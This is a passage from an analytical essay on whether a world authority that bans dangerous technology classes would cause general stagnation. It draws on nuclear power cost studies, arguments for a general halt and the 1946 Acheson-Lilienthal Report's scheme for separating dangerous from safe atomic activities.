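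He concluded that regulators everywhere belong to a single culture. Elites in different countries talk to each other and reach a consensus. Officials follow it because a regulator who deviates and fails gets far more blame than one who fails along with everyone else. His examples are radio spectrum, where nearly every country copied a poor American system, and human cloning, where China followed the consensus though many people had expected it not to. In such a world, policy varies much more over time than between countries.

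Uniform policies aren't necessarily bad, though. Regulators who study the same plane crashes may reach the same conclusions because the conclusions are correct. Hanson replies that the usual policies are not obviously right and often seem obviously wrong, but a short essay can't establish that for so many fields. If national regulators already copy each other, as he argues, then separate countries offer less variety in policy than critics of world government suppose, and a world authority would seem like less of a change.

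Hanson also does not expect a world government to cause stagnation soon. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he says he has long worried that one might rot, commit "civilizational suicide" or stop people from colonizing the universe. But he thinks existing forms of government could not manage a whole world, so a world government would probably not last long. He is more worried about a competent one with the wrong goals. His example is futarchy, his own proposal that people choose goals by voting and policies by betting markets. A world futarchy whose goals were to preserve itself and please its residents might be very good at preventing rivals from arising while humanity comfortably dwindled.

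### Thiel's warning and what Bostrom wrote

Peter Thiel, the investor who cofounded PayPal and the surveillance company Palantir, makes the case in religious terms. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* is based on recordings of four lectures he gave in 2025. In the first, he said the Antichrist of this century is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He expects the Antichrist to come to power by talking constantly about Armageddon and promising peace and safety.

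Thiel had explained the political reasoning in an October 2024 interview for the Hoover Institution. He described two novels from the start of the twentieth century, by Vladimir Solovyov and Robert Hugh Benson, in which a charismatic leader takes over the world. Neither author convincingly explains how. Thiel thinks that weapons invented since then supply the missing explanation, because people who fear the destruction of everything will accept a world state they would otherwise reject. That state would have to monitor every keystroke to stop anyone from programming a dangerous AI. And if it stopped growth, people could only get richer at each other's expense, so politics would become nastier and more totalitarian.

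The first part of this argument is plausible. Bostrom similarly thinks that after easy nukes had destroyed a few great cities, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. The argument is weaker when it assumes that a state that stops dangerous technologies would go on to stop all science. Frightened people have a reason to ban what frightens them, but it's less clear why they would ban new antibiotics.

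In his second lecture, Thiel skipped this step by naming Bostrom, the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as people who "argue for world government to stop science". This is wrong about Bostrom. In the paper on destructive inventions that Thiel and his interviewer had discussed in 2024, Bostrom rejects a general halt to technological development. He argues that strong policing and global governance together would protect against most dangerous inventions, "making it safe to continue scientific and technological development". Nor does he endorse world government outright. He considers the possibility of such inventions one reason for it, but leaves open whether other considerations outweigh that reason.

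Thiel had been more accurate in the Hoover Institution interview, where he described Bostrom's solution as effective world government with extremely effective policing to stop dangerous technologies. But he also said it would force people to have less diverse views. Bostrom does discuss changing people's motives, but concludes that this would be hard and would give only very partial protection.

Thiel could still be right about what would happen. A future world government would not have to follow Bostrom's intentions, and a system able to stop anyone from building a bomb could probably block scientific experiments too.

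### The loss of exit

Thiel compares a world state to "East Germany with no escape". In a world of many countries, inventors and their employers can leave one that has stopped developing, or its leaders can copy a technology that works well in a neighboring country. Under a world authority, dissatisfied people would have nowhere to go, and leaders would have no other country to copy and no rival to force them to reform.

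Bostrom concedes this point. If a harmful ideology or special interest group captured a world government, he writes, it could be "game over for political progress", because the regime might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way. He is writing about politics, but the same holds for a technology ban that has spread too far. If every country had to follow the same nuclear rules, nobody would learn what reactors cost under different ones.

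His older suggestion that a good singleton might maintain different societies in different regions would help a little. One region could require a licence for research near a banned class while another required only notification, and officials could compare the results. But the singleton could not let any region try the banned technology, because one permissive region would defeat the ban.

Exit also works better for copying technologies than for inventing them. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay by AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, notes that a few cities do most of the innovation in any one industry. When regulation crushes such a cluster, it typically doesn't just move abroad. The essay gives the example of advanced reactors in China. China's experimental molten-salt reactor follows a design that ran at Oak Ridge in Tennessee from 1965 to 1969, and another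 of its reactors is based on a German one that ran from 1967 to 1988. Exit allowed China to revive these designs, but only after decades in which hardly anyone had improved them.

### What happened to the cost of nuclear power

The critics' main example is nuclear power. Hanson says strong regulation greatly limited the industry's potential. But the example would show that bans on a class of technology spread only if regulation explained most of the rise in nuclear power's costs and came from a narrower ban, presumably the one on nuclear weapons.

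Researchers usually compare overnight costs, which are what a plant would cost if builders finished it in one night and paid no interest. They often summarize the trend as a learning rate, the fraction by which the cost of a unit of capacity falls each time the total capacity built doubles. To calculate it, they fit the formula C ∝ x^(−b), where C is the unit cost and x is the total capacity built so far, which gives a learning rate of 1 − 2^(−b). Published forecasts for nuclear power use learning rates between 1% and 10%. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined 107 American plants and found a rate of −115%, which means costs more than doubled with each doubling of capacity. Costs also rose within each of the four most common standard designs, so a shift from cheap designs to expensive ones doesn't explain the trend.

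Other countries had very different experiences. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?*, found that costs rose about tenfold in the United States between the 1960s and the 2000s and at least doubled in France. In China they had halved by the early 2000s and have been fairly stable since. The political scientist Roger Pielke gives more detailed figures, as overnight costs per kilowatt in 2010 dollars. The table draws on Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*

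| Country | Earlier plants | Later plants |
|---|---|---|
| United States | about $1,000 (1960s) | nearly $11,000 (completed after 1979) |
| Japan | $1,300–2,400 (begun up to the late 1970s) | $2,200–5,700 (begun from the 1980s to 2004) |
| South Korea | about $3,500 (begun 1972) | $1,690 (begun 1997); $1,762–2,061 (begun 2008–2013) |
| China | about $5,180 (begun 1987) | about $1,300 (most recent) |

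The Chinese figures come from Liu and colleagues, and the others from a 2016 study by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* summarizes the 2016 study, which two of the institute's staff helped to write. The study covered 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all ever built. The researchers concluded that the United States was an outlier and that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to get more expensive. This poses a problem for Hanson's theory of a world culture of regulators, because if other countries had simply copied American rules, their costs should have risen in much the same way.

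Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, rejected this conclusion. They pointed out that overnight costs leave out interest, which matters a great deal for plants that take a decade to build. In their view, the study's own data show costs rising from the 1970s on everywhere except South Korea, whose figures came from the national utility and were not independently audited. They also thought the study understated French costs by €33 billion, out of a true total of €106 billion. Their reply predates the Chinese data, but a similar caution applies there, since Eash-Gates and colleagues note that independently verified costs from China, Japan and South Korea are largely missing.

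Both sides can agree that costs rose in most countries and that they rose unusually steeply in the United States. A cause that was equally strong everywhere could not explain that difference.

### How much regulation contributed

The timing of the rise in nuclear costs fits regulation as a cause fairly well. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, found that across seven countries, costs went from falling rapidly to rising rapidly in the late 1960s and 1970s, while construction stalled. American regulators steadily expanded their demands during this period. According to Pielke, they had 21 guides to acceptable design and construction in 1971 and 143 in 1978. They often applied new requirements to plants already under construction, so builders sometimes had to tear out finished work.

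In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Plants under construction then that opened later had a median cost 2.8 times that of plants completed before the accident. But regulation can't be the whole explanation. Koomey and colleagues note that 40% of American reactor cancellations happened before the accident, when the industry already faced growing competition and uncertain demand. And according to the Breakthrough Institute, St. Lucie 2 in Florida was finished in six years for about $3,100 per kilowatt, under the same national regulator as the plants that cost three times as much.

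Eash-Gates and colleagues tried to separate the causes and found that 72% of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs, such as engineering services, supervision and temporary on-site buildings. Pielke attributes these costs largely to regulatory reviews and design changes. Eash-Gates and colleagues are more cautious, citing a 1988 government account that lists as causes the growing number of safety rules, but also inadequate preparation time, managers distracted by inspections, and low morale. Several of these problems were partly reactions to the rules, so it is hard to isolate the effect of regulation.

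They gave a more precise breakdown for the plant's containment building, a steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material in during an accident. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. About 30% of the increase came from safety staff and inspectors interrupting construction. Another 30% or so came from research and development, including a new design with a much thicker steel shell, partly intended to improve safety. Most of the rest came from declining performance on site. In one survey, for example, workers blamed missing tools and materials for 27% of their unproductive time.

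So regulation probably accounts for at least 30% of the increase for this building, and possibly much more. But the direct costs of the building were only 3–4% of the cost of a plant in 1976 and 1987, and Eash-Gates and colleagues give no equivalent figure for the whole plant. It is fair to conclude from this evidence that regulation made American nuclear power much more expensive, but not that it caused the tenfold increase.

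China's experience also complicates the idea that central control leads to decay. Liu and colleagues credit its low costs to domestic suppliers, cheap state loans and stable rules, and they think centralized governance helped keep designs standardized. American builders dealt with several competing vendors and an adversarial licensing process. A single authority can evidently hold costs down when it wants an industry to succeed. Critics of world government might reply that China could also learn from and compete with foreign industries, while a world authority would have none.

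The link to weapons controls is much weaker than the link to safety rules. Hanson suggests, only as a possibility, that major powers pressed other countries about nuclear power because it is so close to weapons technology. The cost researchers attribute the increase to safety requirements, larger and more complicated designs, poor management, suppliers and finance, none of which is a control on weapons. South Korea accepted the ban on acquiring nuclear weapons and still built some of the cheapest reactors on record. Weapons controls did hold back particular techniques, such as laser enrichment, but they don't explain why reactor construction in Georgia became so slow.

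Nuclear power is therefore evidence that a safety regulator can stall a legal industry without banning anything, but it is poor evidence that a ban on bombs grew into a ban on reactors. A world authority that banned only a few technologies could still do a lot of damage through the agency that licensed everything similar to them.

### Whether one stalled industry holds back the rest

Even if regulation did stall nuclear power, the rest of the economy didn't stall with it. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission forecast that nuclear power would supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000, but its share has been about 20% since the late 1980s. AI Impacts asks what someone in 1978 would have predicted if they had heard that the United States would hardly finish any newly started nuclear plants before 2023. They might have guessed that there would be a nuclear war, an economic collapse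 or a world authority that had got out of hand. Instead, regulation made new plants uneconomic, growth was probably somewhat slower than it would have been, and other industries kept innovating.

The essay lists other technologies that societies have resisted for decades without wider stagnation. Opposition from scientists and activists has prevented even research on some kinds of geoengineering. Regulators have nearly eliminated trials in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. No country openly runs a biological weapons programme, although the Soviet Union secretly kept one after signing the treaty banning such weapons.

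Nora Belrose and Matthew Barnett, two critics of proposals to stop AI development, argued that a lasting ban would need a global government or a worldwide police state to enforce it. In its essay on these proposals, AI Impacts replied that ordinary national regulation has often been enough to stop progress in a field. If so, a ban on one class of technology may not need a world authority, and the loss of exit would not arise.

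These precedents are good evidence that stopping one technology doesn't usually slow progress in others. But utilities that couldn't afford reactors could burn coal and gas instead, and banning a technology with no substitute might do more damage to the economy. The precedents also come from a world of separate countries, so we can't infer from them how a world authority would behave after its first ban.

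The historical pauses were also short. AI Impacts acknowledges that most lasted about 50 years and that there is much less evidence about a pause of 1,000 years. It argues that any institution lasts that long only by persuading each new generation that it is worth keeping, and that a police state is no better at this. That may underestimate how much easier it is to defend a policy when nobody can see the alternative. Americans, by contrast, can look at China's reactors to see whether their own have to be so expensive. The United States now aims to quadruple its nuclear capacity by 2050, and Liu and colleagues expect China, which has approved about ten reactors a year since 2022, to overtake it by 2030.

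## The case for halting technological development generally

A world authority could accept some of the premises held by critics of class bans and still deliberately choose general stagnation, which those critics regard as a disaster. Hardly anyone defends a permanent halt outright. The strongest case for one combines claims from writers who stop short of it: the physicist Michael Nielsen on dangers latent in nature, the computer scientist Anthony Berglas on restricting computers, the French sociologist Jacques Ellul on the unity of technology, and the environmental writer Bill McKibben on whether people need more technology.

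### Dangers that nobody has identified

An authority can ban a class of technology only after somebody has recognized its danger. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful in part), but a black one would by default destroy the civilization that drew it, and people can't put a ball back. A class ban can't stop people from drawing a black ball that everyone expects to be white, but a general halt would.

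*Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) illustrates how experts can miss a danger. In 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. Its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would be inert. The unexpected fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation. Eight years earlier, physicists had investigated whether such an explosion could ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere and end almost all life, and had correctly concluded that it could not.

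Castle Bravo was a weapons test, though, so a ban on thermonuclear weapons would have covered it. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen 2024) gives a better example. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people. Manufacturers switched to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) because they were safer. Scientists took decades to understand that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, so a ban on technologies considered dangerous at the time of the switch would not have covered them.

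Sandberg mentions a general reason for such mistakes, the Collingridge dilemma. People can influence a technology most easily when it is new, but at that stage they rarely know enough about it to see why they should.

The usual reply is that people can deal with problems as they appear. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) describes this as humanity's normal strategy, and thinks that for every stubborn failure, such as asbestos or leaded petrol, institutions have largely overcome the early problems of thousands of innovations. A general halt would keep out new hidden dangers, but it would also make the ones already in use harder to discover and fix. For example, governments agreed to replace CFCs once scientists understood that they were damaging the ozone layer. If technological development had halted in 1950, CFCs would have stayed in refrigerators, and nobody would have done the research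 that revealed the damage or developed the substitutes.

Sometimes people identify a dangerous technology before anyone can build it. Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of the normal ones, and some scientists think immune systems would fail to recognize them. Researchers who had been working on basic elements of mirror life published a joint warning and abandoned the work. Governments banned hostile weather modification in 1977, and Sandberg notes that militarily useful versions still don't exist.

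The argument from unforeseen dangers is therefore strongest for discoveries that cause irreversible harm before anyone can respond. Nielsen calls the worst of these "recipes for ruin", meaning simple, cheap instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage to humanity. He thinks people will probably discover some under present institutions, and that the only protection against a few of them may be to suppress the branches of science that lead to them. But he admits that this is largely an intuition, and that it varies with training. Physicists and chemists tend to have a sense of matter's hidden potential that he thinks many economists lack. Bostrom considers it an open question whether any technology would by default destroy the civilization that invents it.

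### Getting closer to a banned capability

A ban on a known danger may also weaken as the surrounding science advances. Bostrom's fictional Szilard fails to keep the easy bomb secret partly for this reason. At first only a genius could work out how to make it, but as physics progresses, any inventive science student could. If most capabilities are eventually developed as long as research continues, as the completion conjecture implies, then permanently banning one class of technology may require halting development generally.

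According to Nielsen, permitted research can lead to forbidden results because "a deep enough understanding of reality is intrinsically dual use". Gene therapists deliver genes with modified viruses, so they want to control how well a virus evades the immune system and how often it has lethal side effects. Researchers who learn how to reduce a harmful property often learn how to increase it too.

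The AI model Evo 2, which the Arc Institute trained on about 128,000 genomes, shows how hard it is to remove one dangerous class from a general science. Its developers left out all viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants, and the resulting model was extremely poor at generating viruses that infect humans. But they released the model and its training code openly, and Nielsen considers it nearly certain that people could quickly restore this ability by training the model further on such viruses. Gene therapists would have a commercial reason to do so. He does not describe anyone having done this with Evo 2, but a few hundred dollars of extra training was enough for the biologist Kevin Esvelt's group to make a language model much more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic virus.

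Berglas (2008) took this reasoning furthest as a policy. In *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)*, he argued that nobody could ban intelligent programs directly, because once the field was close enough, a small team of clever programmers anywhere could complete one. He proposed that governments instead restrict computing power as a whole by making it illegal to produce faster chips, and ideally also by reducing the power of new processors and destroying existing ones.

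He suggested that a processor running at 10 megahertz with one megabyte of memory would be enough for almost all useful applications except games with high-definition graphics. Such a computer would be about as powerful as an ordinary desktop from 1990 and a thousand times weaker than the computers of his own day. He cited nuclear fuel as a precedent, writing that even if someone invented a safe, affordable car that ran on plutonium, people would still refuse to scatter plutonium throughout society.

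Berglas underestimated what people would lose under his cap. He believed that computers had plateaued in the 1980s and that programmers had developed all the common applications by then. Scientists have since used far more powerful computers to predict protein structures, which now helps them design new proteins. His cap would have prevented this work in order to avoid a danger from a different use of the same chips.

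His proposal also suggests how an authority could enforce a ban without stopping all science. He chose chips because making them takes large teams, heavy investment and extremely precise machinery, so nobody can make them in a garage. If a forbidden capability depends on such a bottleneck, the authority can control the bottleneck and let other research continue. Aguirre (2023) proposed a narrower restriction in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, with hard limits on the computation used to train and run neural networks. Other AI work would continue within those limits.

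Nuclear weapons are an example that supports this reply. Ted Taylor, the leading American designer of nuclear weapons, said he knew a way to make a bomb that was so simple he didn't want to describe it. His comments prompted at least two people to work out plausible home-made designs. As far as Nielsen knows, nobody has built one, perhaps because fissile material is still hard to get. The argument from approach is much stronger for a capability that needs no scarce material or large factory, such as an engineered virus.

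Advancing science can also improve defences. Nielsen points out that societies manage fire with fire-resistant materials, building codes and alarms, rather than by making matches safe. The United States spent more than $300 billion a year on fire safety as of 2014. He suggests that people might one day secure buildings against pathogens in a similar way, since space in a high-containment laboratory costs only a small multiple of San Francisco property. A halt would stop both attackers' tools and these defences from improving. Nielsen warns that defence doesn't automatically keep pace with attack, because it often requires a whole society to coordinate, while an attack may need only one group.

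### Whether technology is a single whole

Both arguments so far would be much weaker if people could reliably keep the useful parts of technology and discard the rest. *The Technological Society* (Ellul, 1964; first published in French in 1954) argues that techniques depend on each other so closely that they form a single whole, and that nobody can separate the good parts from the bad. Ellul's term "technique" covers machines and any standardized procedure for getting a result by the "one best method", from vocational guidance to propaganda.

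Ellul was more worried about dehumanization than extinction. He thought people escape natural necessities, such as hunger, only by submitting to artificial ones. When technique causes a problem, technicians respond with more technique, such as "thinking machines" to help people cope with their technical surroundings. Each remedy makes people more dependent on the system that caused the problem.

Someone who accepts Ellul's claim that technique is one whole, and thinks its harm outweighs its good, has a reason to stop technological development altogether. But Ellul didn't recommend a halt. He called it "vanity" to pretend that anyone can check or guide the technical world. If he was right, a general halt is as hopeless as a ban on one class of technology. Anyone who defends a halt on these grounds therefore has to reject his claim that technique is beyond human control.

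Critics of bans often agree that the good and bad parts of technology are interdependent, but conclude that development should continue. Kurzweil took this interdependence as a reason not to renounce whole fields. The mathematician John von Neumann wrote in a 1955 essay, quoted by Nielsen, that it is "never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". He concluded that "for progress there is no cure" and that safety depends on patience, flexibility and good day-to-day judgement. Reason's *The Technological Society*, a hostile review of Ellul's book, rejects autonomous technique as fantasy and predicts that Ellul's ideas would lead people to stop making new machines and retreat into a new Dark Age.

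If technology is indivisible, an authority has to choose between all of it and none of it, and the choice depends on whether the whole does more good than harm. CFCs are a counterexample to strict indivisibility, because governments ended the use of these harmful chemicals worldwide and people kept their refrigerators. Indivisibility is more plausible for basic knowledge than for products. Quantum mechanics contributed to semiconductors, materials science and much of modern molecular biology, and also to nuclear weapons. Nielsen doubts that people could have had the benefits without the weapons. He says some may think people should have given up the whole theory, but that this view is far from universal.

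McKibben's *Enough* (2003) gives a reason to think that we would lose little by giving up future technology. According to Salon's *Faster! Stronger! Less human!* (2003), he considers life good enough already and regards the promised cures for stupidity, ugliness and madness as "tasty poisons". One of his main targets is germline engineering, which makes genetic changes that children inherit. Kirkus Reviews' *Enough* lists nanotechnology, robotics and attempts to abolish death as other targets, and describes his fear that the rich would engineer their children into a superior species and leave the poor behind.

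These are particular fields, so McKibben's position is closer to bans on several broad classes of technology than to a general halt. According to Gessert's review, McKibben accepts that biotechnology could soon bring better health and longer lives, but thinks pursuing them through germline engineering would mean giving up too much. Only the premise that people have enough extends to technology in general, and it is weakest in medicine. Children with spinal muscular atrophy, which can kill in infancy, did not have enough in 2003, when his book came out. A halt that year would have prevented Zolgensma, a gene therapy for the disease.

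### What a permanent halt would cost

The largest loss from a halt is everything that people would never develop. Nielsen imagines futures without hunger, unnecessary illness or the decline of old age, and with new kinds of minds and experiences. He presents these as possibilities, not forecasts, but the physical room for growth is enormous. Humanity uses about 200 petawatt-hours of energy a year, and the sun gives off more than ten trillion times as much. Nielsen acknowledges that some people would consider a retreat from technology to be progress. They would place less value on what a halt gives up, but they would still have to weigh it against the safety gained.

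A simple calculation shows the trade-off between survival and quality of life. Suppose civilization faces a constant risk *r* of destruction each century, and each century it survives has value *v*. It will last 1/*r* centuries on average, so its expected value is *v*/*r*. If a halt cut the risk from 10% to 5%, civilization would last twenty centuries on average instead of ten, and the halt would be worthwhile if life under it were more than half as good as life without it. These numbers are only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that the risk is constant. If continued development could eventually bring the risk close to zero, civilization would last far longer on average than in either case. If each new discovery raised the risk, as Nielsen fears, the case for a halt would be much stronger.

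A halt also can't remove existing risks. Asteroids and natural pandemics would still threaten people, and defences against them would never improve. Nuclear arsenals would remain too. Nielsen says there are still enough warheads to destroy every city of more than 100,000 people, and that on at least two occasions a single person's decision prevented a full-scale nuclear exchange.

A halt could also come at the wrong time. In Bostrom's account, a period of vulnerability begins when people discover an easy way to cause devastation, and ends when protection becomes affordable or they lose the ability to cause it. A halt during such a period would make it permanent unless the authority also destroyed existing technology, as Berglas wanted to do with computers. Nielsen thinks bioengineering has plausibly already put world-changing destruction within reach of smaller groups. The safest moment to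 stop may therefore have passed, and if the argument from unforeseen dangers is right, no one can know when the next one will come.

Finally, a general halt would need far more policing than most class bans. Sandberg finds that bans work best when the technology needs large, visible infrastructure, when few people want it, and when one body makes and enforces the decisions. A world authority might meet the last condition. But people want cures, cheaper goods and easier work, and they can invent many things with a notebook or an ordinary computer. The US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s and largely failed because people could easily copy algorithms and code.

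A halt has one advantage for enforcement. Under a class ban, violators can use each year's better tools, so enforcement has to keep improving. If a halt held, a secret inventor would have only the tools of the previous generation. However, inspectors would also be limited to existing methods. Nielsen hopes for surveillance that protects people from those who run it, for example by using encryption to screen DNA orders without revealing them, but says nobody yet knows how to build a whole system that way. An authority that stopped all research would have to police everyone with cruder methods or exempt surveillance research from the halt.

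### Whether a temporary halt would be better

A temporary halt would avoid some of these drawbacks. It would delay most benefits instead of losing them, though people who died in the meantime would still miss out. The added exposure to existing dangers might also be small. If those dangers carried a 5% risk of disaster per century, a twenty-year delay would add about a 1% chance of disaster, assuming that later technology would otherwise have ended the danger. The halt would have to reduce the risks of later development by more than that to improve the odds of survival. Policing would be just as intrusive while the halt lasted, and an authority able to enforce it might not want to give up that power.

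It is harder to say what people would gain from stopping all development for twenty years, because this would delay dangerous inventions and the defences against them equally, and they would still arrive in the same order. Sandberg stresses that order can matter a lot, and suggests that people could have prevented the massive pandemics in the Americas if they had invented vaccines before they began long sea voyages. Changing the order requires some research to continue while other research waits.

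A complete pause could still help if people used it to improve their institutions or to agree on treaties before the next dangerous invention. It would help less with unforeseen dangers, because most would stay hidden until research resumed. Von Neumann thought the speed of progress was a large part of the problem. A slower pace would give people more time to notice the side effects of one technology before adopting the next. For that purpose, a lasting slowdown would probably work better than a complete stop followed by a return to full speed.

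Berglas expected his limit on computers to delay disaster by a few decades or centuries. He wanted research on friendly AI to continue meanwhile, though he thought it would probably fail. A pause with such an exemption would be more useful than a complete one, but the authority would have to decide which research counted as safety work, and people who wanted to continue other research would have a strong incentive to describe it as safety work.

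## Can a dangerous class be given a boundary that holds?

An authority that exempts some work from a ban has to define where the banned class ends, in terms its inspectors can apply for decades. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which the US State Department published in March 1946, was a detailed early attempt to do this for a whole field. A board of consultants under David Lilienthal worked out the plan for a committee chaired by Dean Acheson, and J. Robert Oppenheimer was the main author. The report proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own and run every dangerous activity in atomic energy and leave the rest to countries, companies and universities.

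This differs from an ordinary class ban because the authority would do the dangerous work itself. The consultants wanted it to study even atomic explosives, since an agency that knew nothing about new kinds of bomb would not notice somebody building one. But for everyone else, the rule would have worked like a class ban and needed a boundary just as much.

### Forbidding the activity, whatever its purpose

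The consultants rejected the obvious rule of letting everyone develop atomic energy and forbidding only bombs, because civilian and military work share the same processes for much of the way from the mine to the finished product (Wu, 1972, *The Baruch Plan*). A reactor that makes plutonium for power stations also makes it for bombs. Inspectors would have to judge what the owner intended, and only experts could do that. The consultants doubted that good scientists would join what amounted to a police force. They also thought Americans would resent foreign inspectors as much as anyone else would.

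*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* favors forbidding certain activities to everyone except an international authority, whatever their purpose. Its example is uranium mining. If any country may mine uranium for peaceful use, inspectors have to track where the ore goes. If only the authority may mine it, any other mine is itself a "red light," and nobody has to prove what the miners planned to do.

Joy worried about verification because lawful and forbidden work can look alike, which tempts an authority to prohibit both. The consultants deliberately prohibited both. Their rule was easier to enforce than a ban on bombs, but it took uranium mining away from many people who had no interest in bombs.

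### The test for "dangerous"

The consultants called an activity dangerous if it offered a solution to one of the three major problems of making atomic weapons:

1. obtaining the raw materials;
2. producing plutonium or uranium-235 of suitable quality and in suitable quantity;
3. using these materials to make weapons.

One was enough for an activity to count as dangerous, so mining qualified even though a miner would still need huge plants and a weapons factory to make a bomb. An installation also counted if "subtle alterations" would make it useful for bombs. But the consultants exempted amounts of material that were small compared with what a bomb needs. They used this test to sort the field as follows.

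| Activity | Class | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Radioactive tracers for medicine and research | Safe | No security reason to limit them |
| Small reactors using denatured fuel, for research and for making isotopes | Safe | Too little material, and of the wrong quality |
| Power reactors of 100,000 to 1,000,000 kilowatts using denatured fuel | Safe with some supervision | Turning the fuel into a few bombs might take two or three years |
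| Prospecting, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Dangerous | Supplies raw materials |
| Enriching uranium-235 | Dangerous | Produces bomb material |
| Reactors that make plutonium, and plants that extract it | Dangerous | Produce bomb material |
| Research and development on atomic explosives | Dangerous | Leads to weapons |

The consultants rejected the simpler option of giving the authority the whole field. They thought that such a monopoly would disrupt American industry, and that its restrictions would annoy people until they stopped supporting the security measures too. They also expected it to encourage some of the same suspicion and deceit as inspections. If outsiders could work on much of the subject, the authority's experts would have to keep talking to them, which would help prevent "bureaucratic inbreeding". This partly answers Hanson's worry that a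 world authority would rot, because scientists elsewhere would know enough to notice when it fell behind.

However, the free part of the field depended on the forbidden part. The safe power reactors would run on material that only dangerous plants could make, and those plants would also generate power. The consultants estimated that each kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one kilowatt from a dangerous one. This is roughly consistent with the physics, since each atom that splits in a plutonium-making reactor can leave behind about one new atom to split elsewhere. The authority would therefore have owned about half of a large atomic power industry and sold fuel to the rest.

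### Denaturing

The safe reactors in the table were safe largely because of denaturing, which means mixing bomb material with another isotope of the same element. The added isotope makes the material unusable for explosives but leaves it usable as reactor fuel. Isotopes of one element behave alike in chemical reactions, so ordinary chemistry can't separate them. Recovering the bomb material would require a smaller plant of the same general type as the wartime one at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

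The obvious denaturant for uranium is uranium-238, the common isotope, and for plutonium it is mainly plutonium-240, which builds up in power reactors anyway. According to Nuclear Policy 101's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan*, plutonium-240 is much more likely to emit neutrons spontaneously. In a simple bomb, a stray neutron can start the chain reaction too early, so the bomb blows apart before much of the plutonium has split.

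The public could not check most of this because the technical facts were secret. Wu notes that the consultants wanted to keep thorium out of certain reactors but could not say why, since the US government still classified the fact that thorium can turn into fissionable uranium-233. Bostrom's fictional government has the same difficulty explaining its ban on nuclear physics. When the reasons for a boundary are secret, it can look arbitrary to the people who have to obey it, even if it is well founded.

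Some of the public soon came to expect too much of denaturing. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project, gathered twelve of its experts, including Oppenheimer, Hans Bethe and Glenn Seaborg. The Department of State released their clarification on 9 April 1946, less than two weeks after the original publication. They wrote that controls based solely on denaturing would not provide adequate safety. Building a separation plant and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years, or only some months if a plant was already standing. Unless other countries had good reason to think that no such plant existed, it would be "unwise" to count on even a year's warning.

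The experts added that in some cases denaturing would only make a bomb much less effective, rather than prevent it. This turned out to be the more serious weakness. Nuclear Policy 101 reports that scientists had already thought of designs, such as hollow cores, that might overcome early ignition, and that tests in the late 1940s proved these designs worked. In 1962 the United States conducted an underground test in Nevada of a nuclear device containing reactor-grade plutonium. The Department of Energy's *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium* calls the test successful and puts the yield at less than 20 kilotons.

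How much the 1962 test proves depends on what plutonium the device contained. *US 1962 nuclear weapons test of reactor grade Plutonium* (Jones, 2013) notes that the government released only a few facts about the test and that the specifics remain controversial. The Department of Energy defines weapon-grade plutonium as containing no more than 7% plutonium-240, but withholds the composition of the plutonium it tested. If that plutonium was only slightly worse than weapon-grade, the test is weak evidence about plutonium from ordinary power stations, in which the troublesome isotopes can make up as much as 40%.

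The department also explains that American weapons don't use reactor-grade plutonium because it is much more radioactive. Manufacturers would need expensive remote-controlled factories, and soldiers would be exposed to more radiation. A country with better material has good reason to avoid it, but a government with nothing else might accept these drawbacks.

Denaturing has worked better for uranium. Nobody can make a bomb from the low-enriched uranium in an ordinary power station without enriching it further. But some of the uranium-238 that makes this fuel unusable in a bomb turns into plutonium inside the reactor, so denaturing has not made the whole activity safe.

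### "It will not stay fixed"

The consultants had expected to get some things wrong. They wrote that the line between dangerous and safe "will not stay fixed", and that an agency could deserve confidence only if it was able to re-examine that line. They noted that the Oak Ridge separation plants were enormous and used a great deal of power, but that no law of nature required this. Later work on laser enrichment shows they were right to be cautious, since a smaller plant is easier to hide and makes denatured uranium less safe.

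They were also too confident about mining. They thought rich uranium deposits occurred in relatively few places, which would make a monopoly manageable. Wu points out that prospectors later found uranium where nobody had expected it in 1946. Mining still belonged in the dangerous class, but the authority would have had much more ground to watch.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* gives an incomplete plan for changing the boundary between dangerous and safe activities. It recommends that the authority's charter define the clearly dangerous and clearly safe areas and provide a way to reclassify activities as knowledge changes. It leaves open which decisions the authority could make alone and which would need approval from individual nations or a body such as the Security Council. The consultants also asked how the authority could take an activity classed as safe out of national hands if new discoveries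 showed it to be dangerous, but they had no answer.

Suppose the plan had taken effect in 1947 and private companies had built fifty power reactors that ran on denatured plutonium. Once weapons designers learned to use such plutonium, the authority could have taken over the reactors, policed them much more heavily or tolerated a known danger. The owners would have fought a takeover or heavier policing, and tolerating the danger would have defeated the purpose of the boundary.

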